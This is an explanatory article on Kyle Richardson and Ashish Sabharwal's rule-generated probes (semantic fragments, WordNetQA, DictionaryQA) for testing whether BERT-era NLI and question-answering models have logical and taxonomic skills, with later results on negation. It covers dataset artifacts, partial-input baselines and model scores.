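# Kyle Richardson and Ashish Sabharwal's controlled probes and semantic fragments for language models

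## What the two papers asked and why they built their own tests

While at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, computer scientists Kyle Richardson and Ashish Sabharwal published two papers in 2020 on how to tell what a language model can do. Researchers usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The makers of a benchmark have some idea of the skills its questions require, such as simple logic or knowing what words mean. Richardson and Sabharwal asked whether models with high scores actually have those skills. They could not tell from the benchmarks alone, so they wrote programs that generate new sets of questions, each aimed at one skill.

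Richardson and Sabharwal wrote the earlier paper, *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019), with Hai Hu and Lawrence Moss of Indiana University. It tested elementary logic and reasoning about word substitution. It appeared as a preprint in September 2019 and in final form on 3 April 2020 at AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2019) covered definitions and "is a kind of" facts, for example that cooking is a kind of learned behaviour. It appeared as a preprint in December 2019 and in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL) in 2020.

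### The two tasks

The first paper concerns natural language inference, or NLI. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known collection of such pairs, the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which contains 570,152 of them. In one pair, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". In another, the premise "An older and younger man smiling" is neutral towards a hypothesis in which two men laugh at cats on the floor, since the cats may or may not be there.

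Entailment in NLI is looser than in logic. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes the instructions for an early dataset of this kind, which told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. A logician would not accept such an inference, and this matters when someone tries to test logic with NLI models.

The second paper is about "open-domain" multiple-choice question answering, where the model gets a question and answer choices but no passage to look the answer up in. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) give an example from OpenBookQA, their elementary science benchmark, in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* The question is which would let the most heat travel through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. Choosing the spoon requires a fact from the science lesson (metal conducts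 heat) and a fact that students are assumed to know already (steel is a metal). Wrong choices such as the jeans are called distractors.

### The models: BERT and RoBERTa

Both papers test a type of model that was then about a year old. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a language model from Google that learns in two stages. In the first, pre-training, it processes about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without human labels. The training procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random, blanks out most of them, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions of the originals. It also trains the model to predict whether one stretch of text followed another in the source.

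Researchers then fine-tune the model by adding a single output layer suited to their task, such as one with three outputs for the three NLI labels, and training the whole model further on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues said this stage took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors for any result in their paper. For multiple choice, Richardson and Sabharwal fed the model the question with each answer choice in turn and took the choice with the highest probability.

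BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. The larger version scored 86.7% on MultiNLI, the successor to SNLI, beating the previous best by 4.6 points. Less than a year later, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's basic design in *RoBERTa* but changed the training. They used over 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16, trained for longer in bigger batches, and dropped the exercise about consecutive text. RoBERTa beat BERT's published results, and Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained".

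Richardson and colleagues used the smaller version of BERT and two older NLI models. Richardson and Sabharwal used the large versions of both BERT and RoBERTa. All of these models are far weaker than today's, so the papers' methods are now more useful than their outdated scores.

### Why researchers distrusted the benchmarks

SNLI's problems start with how people wrote it. Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They showed the workers the caption of a photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI in much the same way. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents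 and telephone conversations.

People who have to write many such sentences take shortcuts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that writers often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or a cause, and an entailment by replacing a specific word with a general one. Some of these habits may come from the instructions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", Bowman and colleagues had given workers the example answers "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailments in the corpus.

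Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts. To measure them, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises, using only single words and adjacent word pairs. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would get about 35%. Since the task is to judge how two sentences relate, a model given only one of them should not do much better than that.

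Such a model is now called a partial-input baseline. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran one on ten NLI datasets at about the same time. It clearly did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets, and on one, about the roles that people and things play in events, it beat the best reported result with the full input. Researchers still use this check. The 2026 paper *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* describes a hypothesis-only model built on a newer pre-trained network.

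The existence of artifacts does not prove that good models rely on them, so Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The strongest of the three NLI models they tried scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MultiNLI's matched test set. They concluded from this that the models relied heavily on artifacts. Given the large gap, that seems right but incomplete. A model using only the classifier's clues would get nearly all the hard pairs wrong, so one that scored 72.7% on them must also have relied a good deal on the premise, or on clues too subtle for a word-counting classifier.

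Cleaning up the data afterwards is hard. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word in the other two classes, where it becomes a clue to those. Some clues also reflect real inferences that a model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of inference a model gets right, even if the dataset has no artifacts. Poliak makes this point at length in his survey, and contrasts SNLI with FraCaS, a test suite that linguists wrote by hand in the 1990s. FraCaS sorts its examples by phenomenon (quantifiers, comparatives, plurals and so on), but it has only about 350 of them, too few to train a neural network. Richardson and colleagues add that testing a skill properly often requires questions that are hard even for people, such as sentences with several nested negative contexts, and that crowd workers would struggle to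 write or check these.

Exam questions have a different weakness, which is that they aren't written to isolate a single skill. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), including Sabharwal, released ARC, a collection of 7,787 questions from grade-school science tests. One question may require a definition, a causal fact and some reading comprehension, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of these the model lacked. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, had to draw up a set of definitions and employ ten annotators to label what ARC's harder questions require.

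Crowd-written science questions are open to both complaints. Before Mihaylov and colleagues shuffled the choices in OpenBookQA, the correct answer was "A" in 69% of the questions. Even on the finished benchmark, simple baselines, including one that ignored the question text, scored as high as 48%, compared with 25% for guessing.

### The recipe

What the two papers share is a procedure. In outline it runs like this:

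1. Choose a skill that people believe the benchmark requires. Richardson and Sabharwal put some weight on this. Earlier studies had quizzed general language models on all sorts of knowledge, but there is "no clear a priori expectation" that a model which has only learned to predict words should have any particular piece of it. For a model with thousands of science questions behind it, there is.
2. Find a formal source of correct answers. In the first paper this is a set of logical rules covering a semantic fragment, a small part of English whose sentences have exact meanings. In the second it is WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, and a dictionary.
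3. Generate questions from that source by template, and vary their difficulty on purpose. No one has to label the answers, because they follow from the rule or the database entry.
4. Train partial-input baselines on the new questions. For NLI these see only the hypothesis or only the premise; for multiple choice they see only the answer choices. A high score means that the generator has left artifacts of its own, as happened with an early version of the dictionary questions.
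5. Give the questions to models that have trained on the benchmark and never on the new test. This is the zero-shot score.
6. Retrain the models briefly, on at most 3,000 of the new questions, then measure them again on both the new test and the old benchmark.

The last step is there because a low zero-shot score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the wording of the questions is unfamiliar to it. Richardson and Sabharwal therefore treat zero-shot results as a lower bound. If a few examples raise the score and the model keeps its old abilities, they take that as evidence that the skill was largely there already. In the first paper only, Richardson and colleagues also trained models on the fragments from scratch, to see whether the material was learnable at all.

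Rule-made questions are stiffer than ordinary English, and any error in the source ends up in the answer key. With tens of thousands of questions, nobody can check them all by hand. Passing step 4 shows only that the particular baselines found no shortcut.

### Why grade-school science

For the second paper, Richardson and Sabharwal needed a field in which someone had already worked out what the questions demand. School science was the obvious candidate, and their own institute had just had a notable success in it. In September 2019, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, which both men co-wrote, reported that a system called Aristo had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade science exam. Aristo drew on the recent language models, and its high score raised the question of what lay behind it.

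The evidence that definitions and "is a kind of" facts matter in these exams comes partly from OpenBookQA. Mihaylov and colleagues went through 100 training questions and wrote down what a solver would have to know beyond the accompanying science fact. They set aside 21 questions that did not really need the science fact. Of the remaining 79, 16 (20.25%) needed an "is a kind of" fact and 14 (17.72%) needed a definition. Richardson and Sabharwal reverse these figures, citing about 20% for definitions and 18% for "is a kind of" facts. The sample is small, but they also cite similar analyses of other science benchmarks, including one by Boratko and colleagues.

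These proportions also show that a model can score well on a benchmark without having every kind of knowledge it tests. A model with no grasp of "is a kind of" facts would still score about 85% if it guessed among the four choices on every question that needed such a fact and got everything else right.

Richardson and Sabharwal also looked at models for everyday common-sense questions, and those models did worse on the new tests. They kept to science because far less work existed on what common-sense questions require, so a failure there would have been harder to interpret. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) still uses ARC's Challenge Set, among other tests, to compare current models.

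### Two meanings of "probe"

Richardson and Sabharwal call their question sets probes, but in the same field the word can also mean a small, separate classifier. A researcher trains the classifier to recover something about a sentence, such as its length or the order of its words, from the list of numbers that a model computes internally for that sentence. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present somewhere inside the model, whether or not the model uses it. Poliak's survey calls these auxiliary or diagnostic classifiers and traces the general method to a 2017 paper by Yossi Adi and colleagues.

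A controlled probe, in Richardson and Sabharwal's sense, is a test set whose only evidence is the answers the model gives, without any examination of the model's internals.

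## Testing negation, quantifiers and monotonicity with generated sentences

To generate NLI questions with reliable answers, a program needs sentences whose logical relations it can compute. Nobody can do this for English as a whole, but logicians have long done it for small parts of the language. In a paper published in 1973, Richard Montague translated a limited portion of English, including words such as "every" and "a", into formal logic. Following a 2004 paper by Ian Pratt-Hartmann, Richardson and colleagues define a semantic fragment as a subset of a language together with a semantics that translates its sentences into a formal system, such as first-order logic. A program can then use the translations to calculate whether a premise entails a hypothesis.

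They built eight fragments. Six cover elementary logic, and two cover monotonicity, which concerns when replacing a word with a more general or more specific one keeps a true sentence true.

### The six logic fragments

The sentences in the logic fragments are deliberately dull. They describe who has visited which place or person and who is taller than whom. Most of the templates come from Salvatore, Finger and Hirata, who wrote them in 2019 for a simpler task with two labels, entailment and contradiction. Richardson and colleagues adapted them to three labels, added more rules, and wrote the conditionals fragment themselves.

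The negation fragment has the simplest template. Its premise states that a person did only one thing of a given kind, as in "Dave has only visited Israel". The label depends on what the hypothesis denies. "Dave didn't visit Israel" contradicts the premise, "Dave didn't visit Russia" follows from it, and "Bill didn't visit Israel" is neutral.

For conditionals, the premise combines "if p then q" with either p or its denial. Given "Dave visited Israel, and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia", the hypothesis "Bill visited Russia" is an entailment and "Bill didn't visit Russia" is a contradiction. If the premise instead begins "Dave didn't visit Israel", both hypotheses are neutral. Inferring that Bill didn't visit Russia would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

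One quantifier template has the logical form ∃x∀y p(x, y), which means that some x stands in the relation p to every y. An English example is "Someone visited every person". This sentence entails "A person visited Mark" and is neutral towards "Tim didn't visit someone", since Tim may or may not be the visitor.

The other three fragments work in the same way:

- **Boolean coordination:** "Travis, Arthur, Henry and Dan have only visited Georgia" entails "Dan didn't visit Rwanda".
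- **Counting:** a premise listing everyone Nellie has visited entails "Nellie has visited more than 10 people" if the list is long enough.
- **Comparatives:** if John is taller than both Gordon and Erik, and Mitchell is John's height, it remains open whether Erik is taller than Gordon, so that hypothesis is neutral. A premise of this kind can list up to 15 people.

For each logic fragment, Richardson and colleagues generated 3,000 training examples, 1,000 development examples for choosing between versions of a model, and 1,000 test examples. The test examples use names of people and places that never occur in training, so a model can't rely on associations with particular names. They kept the training sets small to see how much a model could learn from little data.

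Labels generated by rules can still be questionable. In one example printed by Richardson and colleagues, the premise is "Laurie has only visited Nephi, Marion has only visited Calistoga", and "Laurie didn't visit Calistoga" is labeled a contradiction. By their own template, it should be entailment. The error may be only in the printed example, which readers can check against the data and code that Hu, Moss and colleagues have put on GitHub. Another printed example labels "Virgil didn't visit Barry" neutral, given that everyone has visited every place. That is right if Barry is a person, but Barry is also a town in Wales, and a model that interpreted the name as the town would be correct to answer "contradiction".

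### How the monotonicity fragments work

If the sentence "every dog danced" is true, it stays true when the noun becomes more specific ("every poodle danced") or the verb becomes more general ("every dog moved"). Logicians call the noun's position downward monotone and the verb's upward monotone, and mark them with arrows: every dog↓ danced↑.

Richardson and colleagues turned this into a generator in five steps:

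1. They wrote a lexicon of about 100 words and a simple grammar for combining them.
2. They marked by hand how each of 14 types of quantifier, such as "some", "no", "most" and "at most 4", affects the positions around it. They did the same for "not" and "without".
3. A program by Hu and Moss used these marks to assign an arrow to every word in a generated sentence. It assigned an equals sign where neither direction is safe in general, as with the noun after "exactly 5".
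4. A hand-made knowledge base supplied orderings from specific to general: poodle ≤ dog ≤ mammal ≤ animal for nouns, waltz ≤ dance ≤ move for verbs, and every ≤ most ≤ some for quantifiers.
5. Another program replaced words in the direction of their arrows to make entailments, and in the opposite direction to make neutral pairs. For contradictions it used simple rules, such as changing "every" to "no" in the subject or negating the main verb.

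For the premise "every dog danced", this gives:

| Hypothesis | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Every poodle danced | dog → poodle, with the arrow | Entailment |
| Every dog moved | danced → moved, with the arrow | Entailment |
| Every mammal danced | dog → mammal, against the arrow | Neutral |
| Every dog waltzed | danced → waltzed, against the arrow | Neutral |
| No dog danced | every → no | Contradiction |

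Putting "not" in front reverses the arrows, giving "not every dog↑ danced↓". If not every dog danced, at least one dog didn't. That dog is a mammal, so not every mammal danced. But "not every poodle danced" is now neutral, because the dog that didn't dance may have been a terrier. A model therefore needs both the information that poodles are dogs and a way to determine whether the sentence allows a word to be replaced with a broader or a narrower one.

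Substitutions can be chained. "All black mammals saw exactly 5 stallions who danced" entails "A brown or black poodle saw exactly 5 stallions who danced" in three steps. First, "mammals" becomes "poodles", because the noun after "all" can be replaced with a more specific one. Then "all" becomes "a", which gives "a black poodle". Finally, "black poodle" becomes "brown or black poodle", because the noun phrase after "a" can be replaced with a more general one.

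The second of these steps assumes that there are black poodles. In modern logic, "every unicorn danced" is true, because no unicorn failed to dance, while "some unicorn danced" is false. The ordering every ≤ some therefore holds only if the things named exist. Similarly, "every dog danced" and "no dog danced" contradict each other only if there are dogs, since both would be true in a world without them. People normally assume that dogs exist when they talk about them, but the assumption is less obvious for narrower descriptions.

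Richardson and colleagues say that the arrows can be proved correct. The proof covers the calculation from the hand-made marks, and those marks reflect decisions about English. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) describes a continuing debate among linguists over some of the words involved. "Many", which appears in the rule for making contradictions, can mean either a large number or a large proportion. If many dogs danced, a large number of mammals danced, but perhaps not a large proportion of all mammals.

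The simple version of the monotonicity fragment uses five quantifiers and at most one relative clause (such as "who danced") per example. The hard version uses all 14 quantifiers and up to three relative clauses. Both use the same small vocabulary, so the added difficulty comes from structure.

### Scores before any training on the fragments

Richardson and colleagues tested BERT alongside two older NLI models. ESIM reads each sentence in order and then aligns words across the pair. Decomp-Attn also compares words across the pair but ignores their order, which seriously limits its ability to distinguish "John is taller than Gordon" from "Gordon is taller than John". The lower half of the table gives the baselines, which are simple networks trained on the fragments themselves.

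| Model | Training data | SNLI (%) | Logic, mean of six (%) | Monotonicity, mean of two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MultiNLI | 91.0 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| BERT | SNLI | 90.7 | 46.1 | 56.8 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 88.5 | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Decomp-Attn | SNLI | 86.4 | 42.1 | 48.4 |
| Hypothesis only | The set being tested | 69.0 | 49.3 | 56.7 |
| Premise only | The fragments | – | 44.3 | 57.4 |
| Premise and hypothesis | The fragments | – | 52.0 | 59.1 |
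| Commonest label | None | 34.2 | 34.6 | 34.0 |

(The text of the paper gives MultiNLI, rather than SNLI, as the training data for ESIM and Decomp-Attn.)

BERT's accuracy was over 40 points lower on the logic fragments than on SNLI, but it did not do badly on every new test. It scored 95.8% on Breaking NLI, a set by Glockner and colleagues that targets simple inferences about word meanings, compared with 68.7% for ESIM and 49.9% for Decomp-Attn. BERT could make most of the inferences about word meanings that troubled earlier models, but still did badly when the answer depended on "only", "if" or "every".

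Richardson and colleagues also say that the baselines did poorly, and conclude that the fragments are not trivial. That is fair, given scores of 49.3% and 56.7%. But the hypothesis-only network did much better than the 34% from always guessing the most common label, so the fragments contained some artifacts. On monotonicity, showing the simple network both sentences improved on the hypothesis alone by just 2.4 points, so it could have learned most of what it learned there from the hypothesis.

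These clues probably did little to raise BERT's zero-shot scores, because BERT had no chance to learn them, but they make its 62.8% on monotonicity look less impressive. Clues from its earlier training may even have lowered its scores. In SNLI, negation in the hypothesis often signals a contradiction, whereas the negation fragment puts "didn't" in hypotheses with all three labels. A model that had learned this pattern from SNLI would mislabel most of them. The averages can't show whether this happened.

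### Training on the fragments alone

Richardson and colleagues also trained NLI models on each fragment without any SNLI or MultiNLI data. In nearly every case, at least one model mastered the fragment, and counting was the hardest. BERT also handled a version of the monotonicity test with all the nouns and verbs replaced by ones absent from training.

However, the resulting models scored below chance on ordinary NLI benchmarks and on a human-written diagnostic test designed to cover many of the same logical phenomena. Learning the fragments thus did not give the models a general ability to handle negation or quantifiers in sentences written by other people. This is also a reason for caution about earlier studies of this kind, whose main result was that models could learn a fragment.

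The latest zero-shot scores on the original fragments come from *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars* (Sileo, 2024). Sileo used DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, which had already been trained on a large collection of NLI datasets. The base model scored 63.6% and the large model 67.6%, a modest improvement on BERT's average of about 51% with the eight fragments weighted equally. Extra training on other generated logic problems could help or harm, so skill at one kind of artificial logic does not guarantee skill at another. The large model reached 75.4% after training on one mixture of problems, while the base model fell to 48.7% after training on a dataset called RuleTaker.

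Models trained on the fragments now score close to 100%. For example, tasksource's *ModernBERT base nli*, a small model, scores 99%. Nobody appears to have published results on the original fragments for current large language models. These models would probably do far better than BERT, but how much better, and on which fragments, is unknown.

### What BERT did with "not"

BERT averaged 62.8% on monotonicity, but that score doesn't show what kind of mistake it was making. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used a more natural test to find out. They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one from WordNet. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", while the reverse pair is neutral. Without "not",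 the two labels would swap. Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 such pairs, split equally between entailment and neutral.

BERT, trained on SNLI, labeled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" correctly but only 2.2% of those with it. Random guessing would have scored far higher, so BERT evidently used the fact that flowers are plants but answered as though the "not" were absent. Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences, which gave BERT little chance to learn otherwise. MultiNLI has about 18,000, but adding it to the training data barely changed the results, perhaps because few of those examples depend on monotonicity.

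Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT on some of the negated pairs and tested it on others with different nouns. It scored 90.0% and kept its score on SNLI. To find out how BERT solved the task, they wrote down the simplest procedure for it: work out which noun is more general, then reverse the answer if the sentence contains "not". They looked for the result of the first step at 36 places inside the network. Small classifiers could predict it from nearly all of them, but this didn't show whether BERT used it.

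In a stronger test, Geiger and colleagues overwrote the internal vector at one place in BERT, while it processed one pair, with the vector from another pair. They then checked whether the answer flipped when it should under the procedure. They did this for every combination of two pairs, about seven million in all. Within four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 pairs, BERT behaved as the procedure predicts. Chance alone would be expected to produce practically no group larger than 20. These groups make up at most 9% of the dataset, which is why "partially" in the paper's title is accurate. They searched only one place thoroughly, so the true share may be higher.

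### Negation in current models

Researchers still generate logic questions by rule, though the questions have become harder. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) studies the sort of "not" found in rulebooks, where a person counts as not guilty if nobody can establish guilt. When such rules depend on each other in a circle, different formal readings of "not" can give different answers. An example is whether a holds given four rules: a if b, b if not c, c if not d, and d if not b. If b is true, c must be false, so d must be true, but d requires b to be false. Assuming b is false also leads to a contradiction, so the rules have no consistent solution. On a "credulous" reading, a holds if it is true in at least one consistent solution, so the answer is no. On a "skeptical" reading, a holds if it is true in all of them, so the answer is trivially yes. Of two further readings,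 one gives "undefined" and the other leads to a computation that never ends.

Bao and colleagues stated in the prompt which reading to use, and had logic solvers compute the correct answers. On their main set of 120 programs, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right. The best of three open models, Qwen2.5-coder 32B, scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the reading. All three open models often changed their answers when only the order of the rules changed. These models have only 8 to 32 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest open models. The perfect scores are also limited evidence, because every program in the main set had the same nominal depth and width.

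Claude Sonnet 5 did much worse on what looks like an easier task. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer, here Madrid, about 40% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time. The rate across all eight models ranged from 37% to 71%. Some of these repeated answers may reflect a sensible guess that the user mistyped, since people rarely ask such questions. Even so, the ability to apply a negation rule spelled out in the prompt evidently doesn't ensure that a model will respond correctly to an unexpected "not".

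The best models seem to have less trouble with quantifiers. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, and six of them judged logical validity correctly more than 95% of the time. There is less recent evidence on monotonicity. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) examined how two small models identify which part of a sentence a negation governs, and suggested extending the method to monotonicity.

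*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside current models, using sentences very similar to those in the negation fragment, such as "John did not visit PlaceA". It proposes that a model determines two values. The first, m, is 1 if the premise and the claim describe the same event and 0 if not. The second, ρ, is +1 if they are both affirmative or both negative and −1 if not. The answer is the product m × ρ, where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown.

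They tested this on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini without further training, again by transplanting parts of the models' internal states between prompts. Transplanting the part corresponding to ρ between prompts with matching events changed the answers as predicted over 99% of the time. For m, the figure was about 90%. The ρ part also worked for "never" and "failed to", although they had located it using only "did not". It did not transfer reliably between prompts with different events, so the two models may not compute a simple product.

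The scheme also fails when quantifiers are involved. "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA" have different subjects, so m is 0 and the scheme predicts "unknown", but the correct answer is "false".

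## Testing definitions and taxonomic reasoning with WordNet and a dictionary

The monotonicity fragments depended on a short, handmade list of orderings such as poodle ≤ dog ≤ mammal. WordNet contains links of the same kind for a large part of the English vocabulary. It has about 117,000 concepts, each with a definition (called a gloss) and one or more words that express it. About 33,000 concepts also have example sentences, and many have "is a kind of" links to other concepts. Richardson and Sabharwal used WordNet to generate over 300,000 multiple-choice questions, called WordNetQA. They generated a smaller set of about 7,000, called DictionaryQA, from GCIDE, a free English dictionary whose text comes largely from Webster's 1913 dictionary.

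### From database entries to questions

Richardson and Sabharwal first turned WordNet and the dictionary GCIDE into triples of the form (relation, source, target). The source is a concept, and the target can be its definition, an example sentence, a word for it, or another concept. In WordNet, for example, (isa↑, poet laureate, poet) means that a poet laureate is a kind of poet, while isa↓ links a general concept to a more specific one. GCIDE has no such links, so its triples cover only definitions, examples and words.

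Templates then combine the triples into questions with one right answer and four distractors. The wording imitates questions in the science benchmarks.

| Type | Example question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | In "The baby nestled her head", how is "nestled" best defined? | Position comfortably |
| Synonym | Which set of words fits the definition of grammatical gender? | The set containing "gender" |
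| Hypernym | In "The thief eluded the police", "eluded" is a type of what? | Escape event |
| Hyponym | Given "they awaited her arrival", which of these is a specific type of arrival? | Crash landing |
| Word sense (GCIDE) | As for definitions | The sense that fits the sentence |

The example sentence shows which meaning of a word is intended. "He cashed a check at the bank" rules out riverbanks. In the word-sense questions, most of the distractors are other definitions of the same word. GCIDE has separate entries for "gift" as anything given, as a bribe and as a talent, so a question about "a gift for speaking" could list all three as answer choices.

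One hypernym question is based on the sentence "The toddler could count". WordNet lists several meanings of "count", and the one that fits here is labeled count.v.03. The triple (isa↑, count.v.03, recite.v.02) records that counting in this sense is a kind of reciting. The question therefore asks what "count" is a type of, and the right answer is "recite event", followed by its definition. The program takes distractors from the other concepts below "recite". "Spell event" comes from the level directly below, and "misspell event" from one level further down. Both have something to do with a toddler reciting things, so a model can't rule them out as off topic.

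Two definitions make this precise. The first collects everything above or below a concept:

HOPS(c, r) = {(isaʳ, c, c′) ∈ T} ∪ HOPS(c′, r)

Here c is a concept, r is a direction (↑ or ↓), and T is the set of all "is a kind of" triples. The program takes every concept c′ one link away from c, then every concept one link away from those, and so on. Most WordNet concepts have no more than five hops, and Richardson and Sabharwal used five as the default limit.

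The other definition covers the distractors in the "count" example:

SISTER_ℓ(c) = {x ∈ HOPS_{ℓ−1}(c̃, ↓) | (isa↑, c, c′) ∈ T, (isa↑, c̃, c′) ∈ T, c̃ ≠ c}

c̃ is a sister of c, meaning both are directly below the same parent c′. The set contains only the sisters if ℓ is 1, and also the concepts directly below them if ℓ is 2. For example, "spell" is in the 1-deep sister family of "count", and "misspell" is added at depth 2.

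Distractors for hypernym questions come from the sister family and from the concepts below the target. A question about dogs, with "mammal" as the right answer, might offer "wolf" and "poodle" as distractors. Definition and synonym questions also use concepts above the target. The program pairs the same question and answer with several sets of distractors, which turned 6,697 hyponym items into 35,243 questions.

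### What a model could do without the question

Richardson and Sabharwal's partial-input baselines saw only the five answer choices. Guessing would give 20%.

A simple model of this kind scored 56% on the first version of DictionaryQA. This was partly because only entries with an example sentence could supply a question, so the right answer always came from such an entry, while distractors could come from any entry. The definitions in entries without examples evidently differed enough for a model to recognise them. After Richardson and Sabharwal removed the distractors taken from those entries, the same type of model scored 32.1% on the test set.

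Richardson and Sabharwal had less success with the hypernym questions. They tried filtering the questions several times, but versions of BERT and RoBERTa given only the answer choices still reached 54.4% and 57.3% on the test set, and they could not identify the cause. One possible explanation is that the right answer lies above the target concept while the distractors mostly lie below or beside it. The right answer would then often be the most general of the five, and a model could learn to pick whichever choice sounds most general. A choices-only model built on older word vectors reached just 46.0%, so testing only weaker models would have understated the problem.

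This bias seriously weakens the hypernym probe as a test of models trained on it. It matters less for zero-shot scores, as with the artifacts in the logic and monotonicity fragments.

### Zero-shot scores and human estimates

The models had been trained on about 34,600 science questions from five collections, including OpenBookQA and ARC. RoBERTa had also been trained on RACE, a large set of reading-comprehension questions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test sets. The "older networks" are non-transformer models that Richardson and Sabharwal trained directly on the probes.

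| Questions | RoBERTa, zero-shot | BERT, zero-shot | Best older network | Best choices-only model | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 77.1 | 55.7 | 51.8 | 28.6 | 91.2 |
| Synonyms | 64.2 | 60.9 | 56.0 | 40.1 | 87.4 |
| Hypernyms | 71.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 57.3 | 96* |
| Hyponyms | 58.6 | 27.0 | 64.2 | 37.5 | 95.5* |
| Word senses | 55.1 | 42.9 | 53.5 | 33.3 | 95.6* |

(*Test set filtered to remove questions that people got wrong.)

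RoBERTa did far better than chance on every probe. It beat the older networks by 25 points on definitions, although they had 3,000 examples to learn from, but it did worse than them on hyponyms. BERT was barely above chance on hyponyms, though some of RoBERTa's lead over it may come from RACE.

Richardson and Sabharwal estimated human performance by having five Mechanical Turk workers answer each question and taking the majority answer. For definitions and synonyms, the workers answered a random sample of 500 test questions. They had almost no training, so the estimates are probably low. For hypernyms, hyponyms and word senses, Richardson and Sabharwal then removed questions that the workers had answered wrongly, so the human scores of around 96% on the remaining questions are partly a result of the filtering.

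The filtering probably helped the models too. On the unfiltered development questions, RoBERTa's zero-shot accuracy was 53.2% for hypernyms and 48.5% for hyponyms, well below its test scores. Some of the discarded questions must have been faulty and others merely hard, so RoBERTa's accuracy on all the sound questions was probably between its unfiltered and test scores.

### Closer distractors and longer chains

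Richardson and Sabharwal also broke these averages down by type of distractor and number of hops. RoBERTa consistently did best with random distractors and worst with distractors close to the target in WordNet. In one comparison, its zero-shot accuracy fell from 88% with random distractors to 64% with concepts directly above or below the target, so testing it only with random distractors would have given much too high an estimate of its ability.

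Accuracy also depended on distance within the taxonomy. On hyponym questions with immediate sisters as distractors, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 47% at one hop to 15% at four. That is below chance, so RoBERTa apparently tended to score some of the distractors above the right answer. Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that these models have a limited ability to combine several "is a kind of" links.

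Another possible explanation is that concepts further down in WordNet tend to be more specialised and have rarer names, so a model might fail at four hops just because it doesn't know the word. To rule this out, one would have to show that a model gets each link right and still misses the whole chain.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a roughly similar experiment that Lin and Ng ran on BERT in 2022. Lin and Ng used a classifier to detect hypernym pairs from BERT's internal representations. When the classifier detected both links of a two-link chain, it also detected the relation between its ends about 80% of the time. This is some evidence that BERT's representations reflect chains as well as single links. However, the classifier's training examples included indirect pairs, which made its task easier.

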